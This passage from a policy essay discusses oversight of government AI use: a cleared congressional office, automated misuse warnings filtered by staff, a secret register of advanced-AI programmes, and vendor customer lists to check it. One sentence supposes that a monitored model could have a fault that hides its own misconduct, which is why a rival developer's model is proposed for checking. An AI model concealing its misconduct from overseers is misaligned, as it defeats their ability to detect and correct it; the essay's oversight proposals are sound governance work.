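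To make this work, O'Keefe proposes a congressional office with its own cleared experts, divided into majority and minority staff. The division is sensible because the party out of power has the strongest motive to look for abuse. O'Keefe admits that Congress is gridlocked and that the process could slow the government down. The process would suit a new system for choosing whom to prosecute better than a routine chatbot update.

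Forethought suggests sending automated warnings to congressional committees or to something like the FISA court, which reviews surveillance requests. A committee could not read every false alarm from a system with millions of prompts a month, so its staff would have to filter them first, and could use AI to do it. *Mass surveillance, red lines, and a crazy weekend* (2026), a post on the blog Windows on Theory, argues that AI can scale oversight just as it scales surveillance. The staff should use another developer's model, in case the one they are checking has a fault that also hides its own misconduct.

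None of these bodies can inspect a system it does not know about. Agencies must publish inventories of how they use AI, but they can leave out national security uses, according to the ACLU and CDT. *Government AI Use as a Monitoring Primitive* notes that audits have also found the published inventories incomplete or inaccurate. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) proposes a register of every government programme that uses the most advanced AI. Details in the register could be secret, but not the existence of each record. The Pentagon would probably object that even a bare entry can reveal a sensitive programme. Letting only cleared members and staff of the intelligence committees read the register would address much of that objection.

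Vendors could help check such a register without reading any prompts. A developer knows which agencies and integrators have received its models, and a cloud operator knows which customers are paying to run them. If they sent those lists to the committees each year, staff could compare them with the Pentagon's register and ask about any missing systems.
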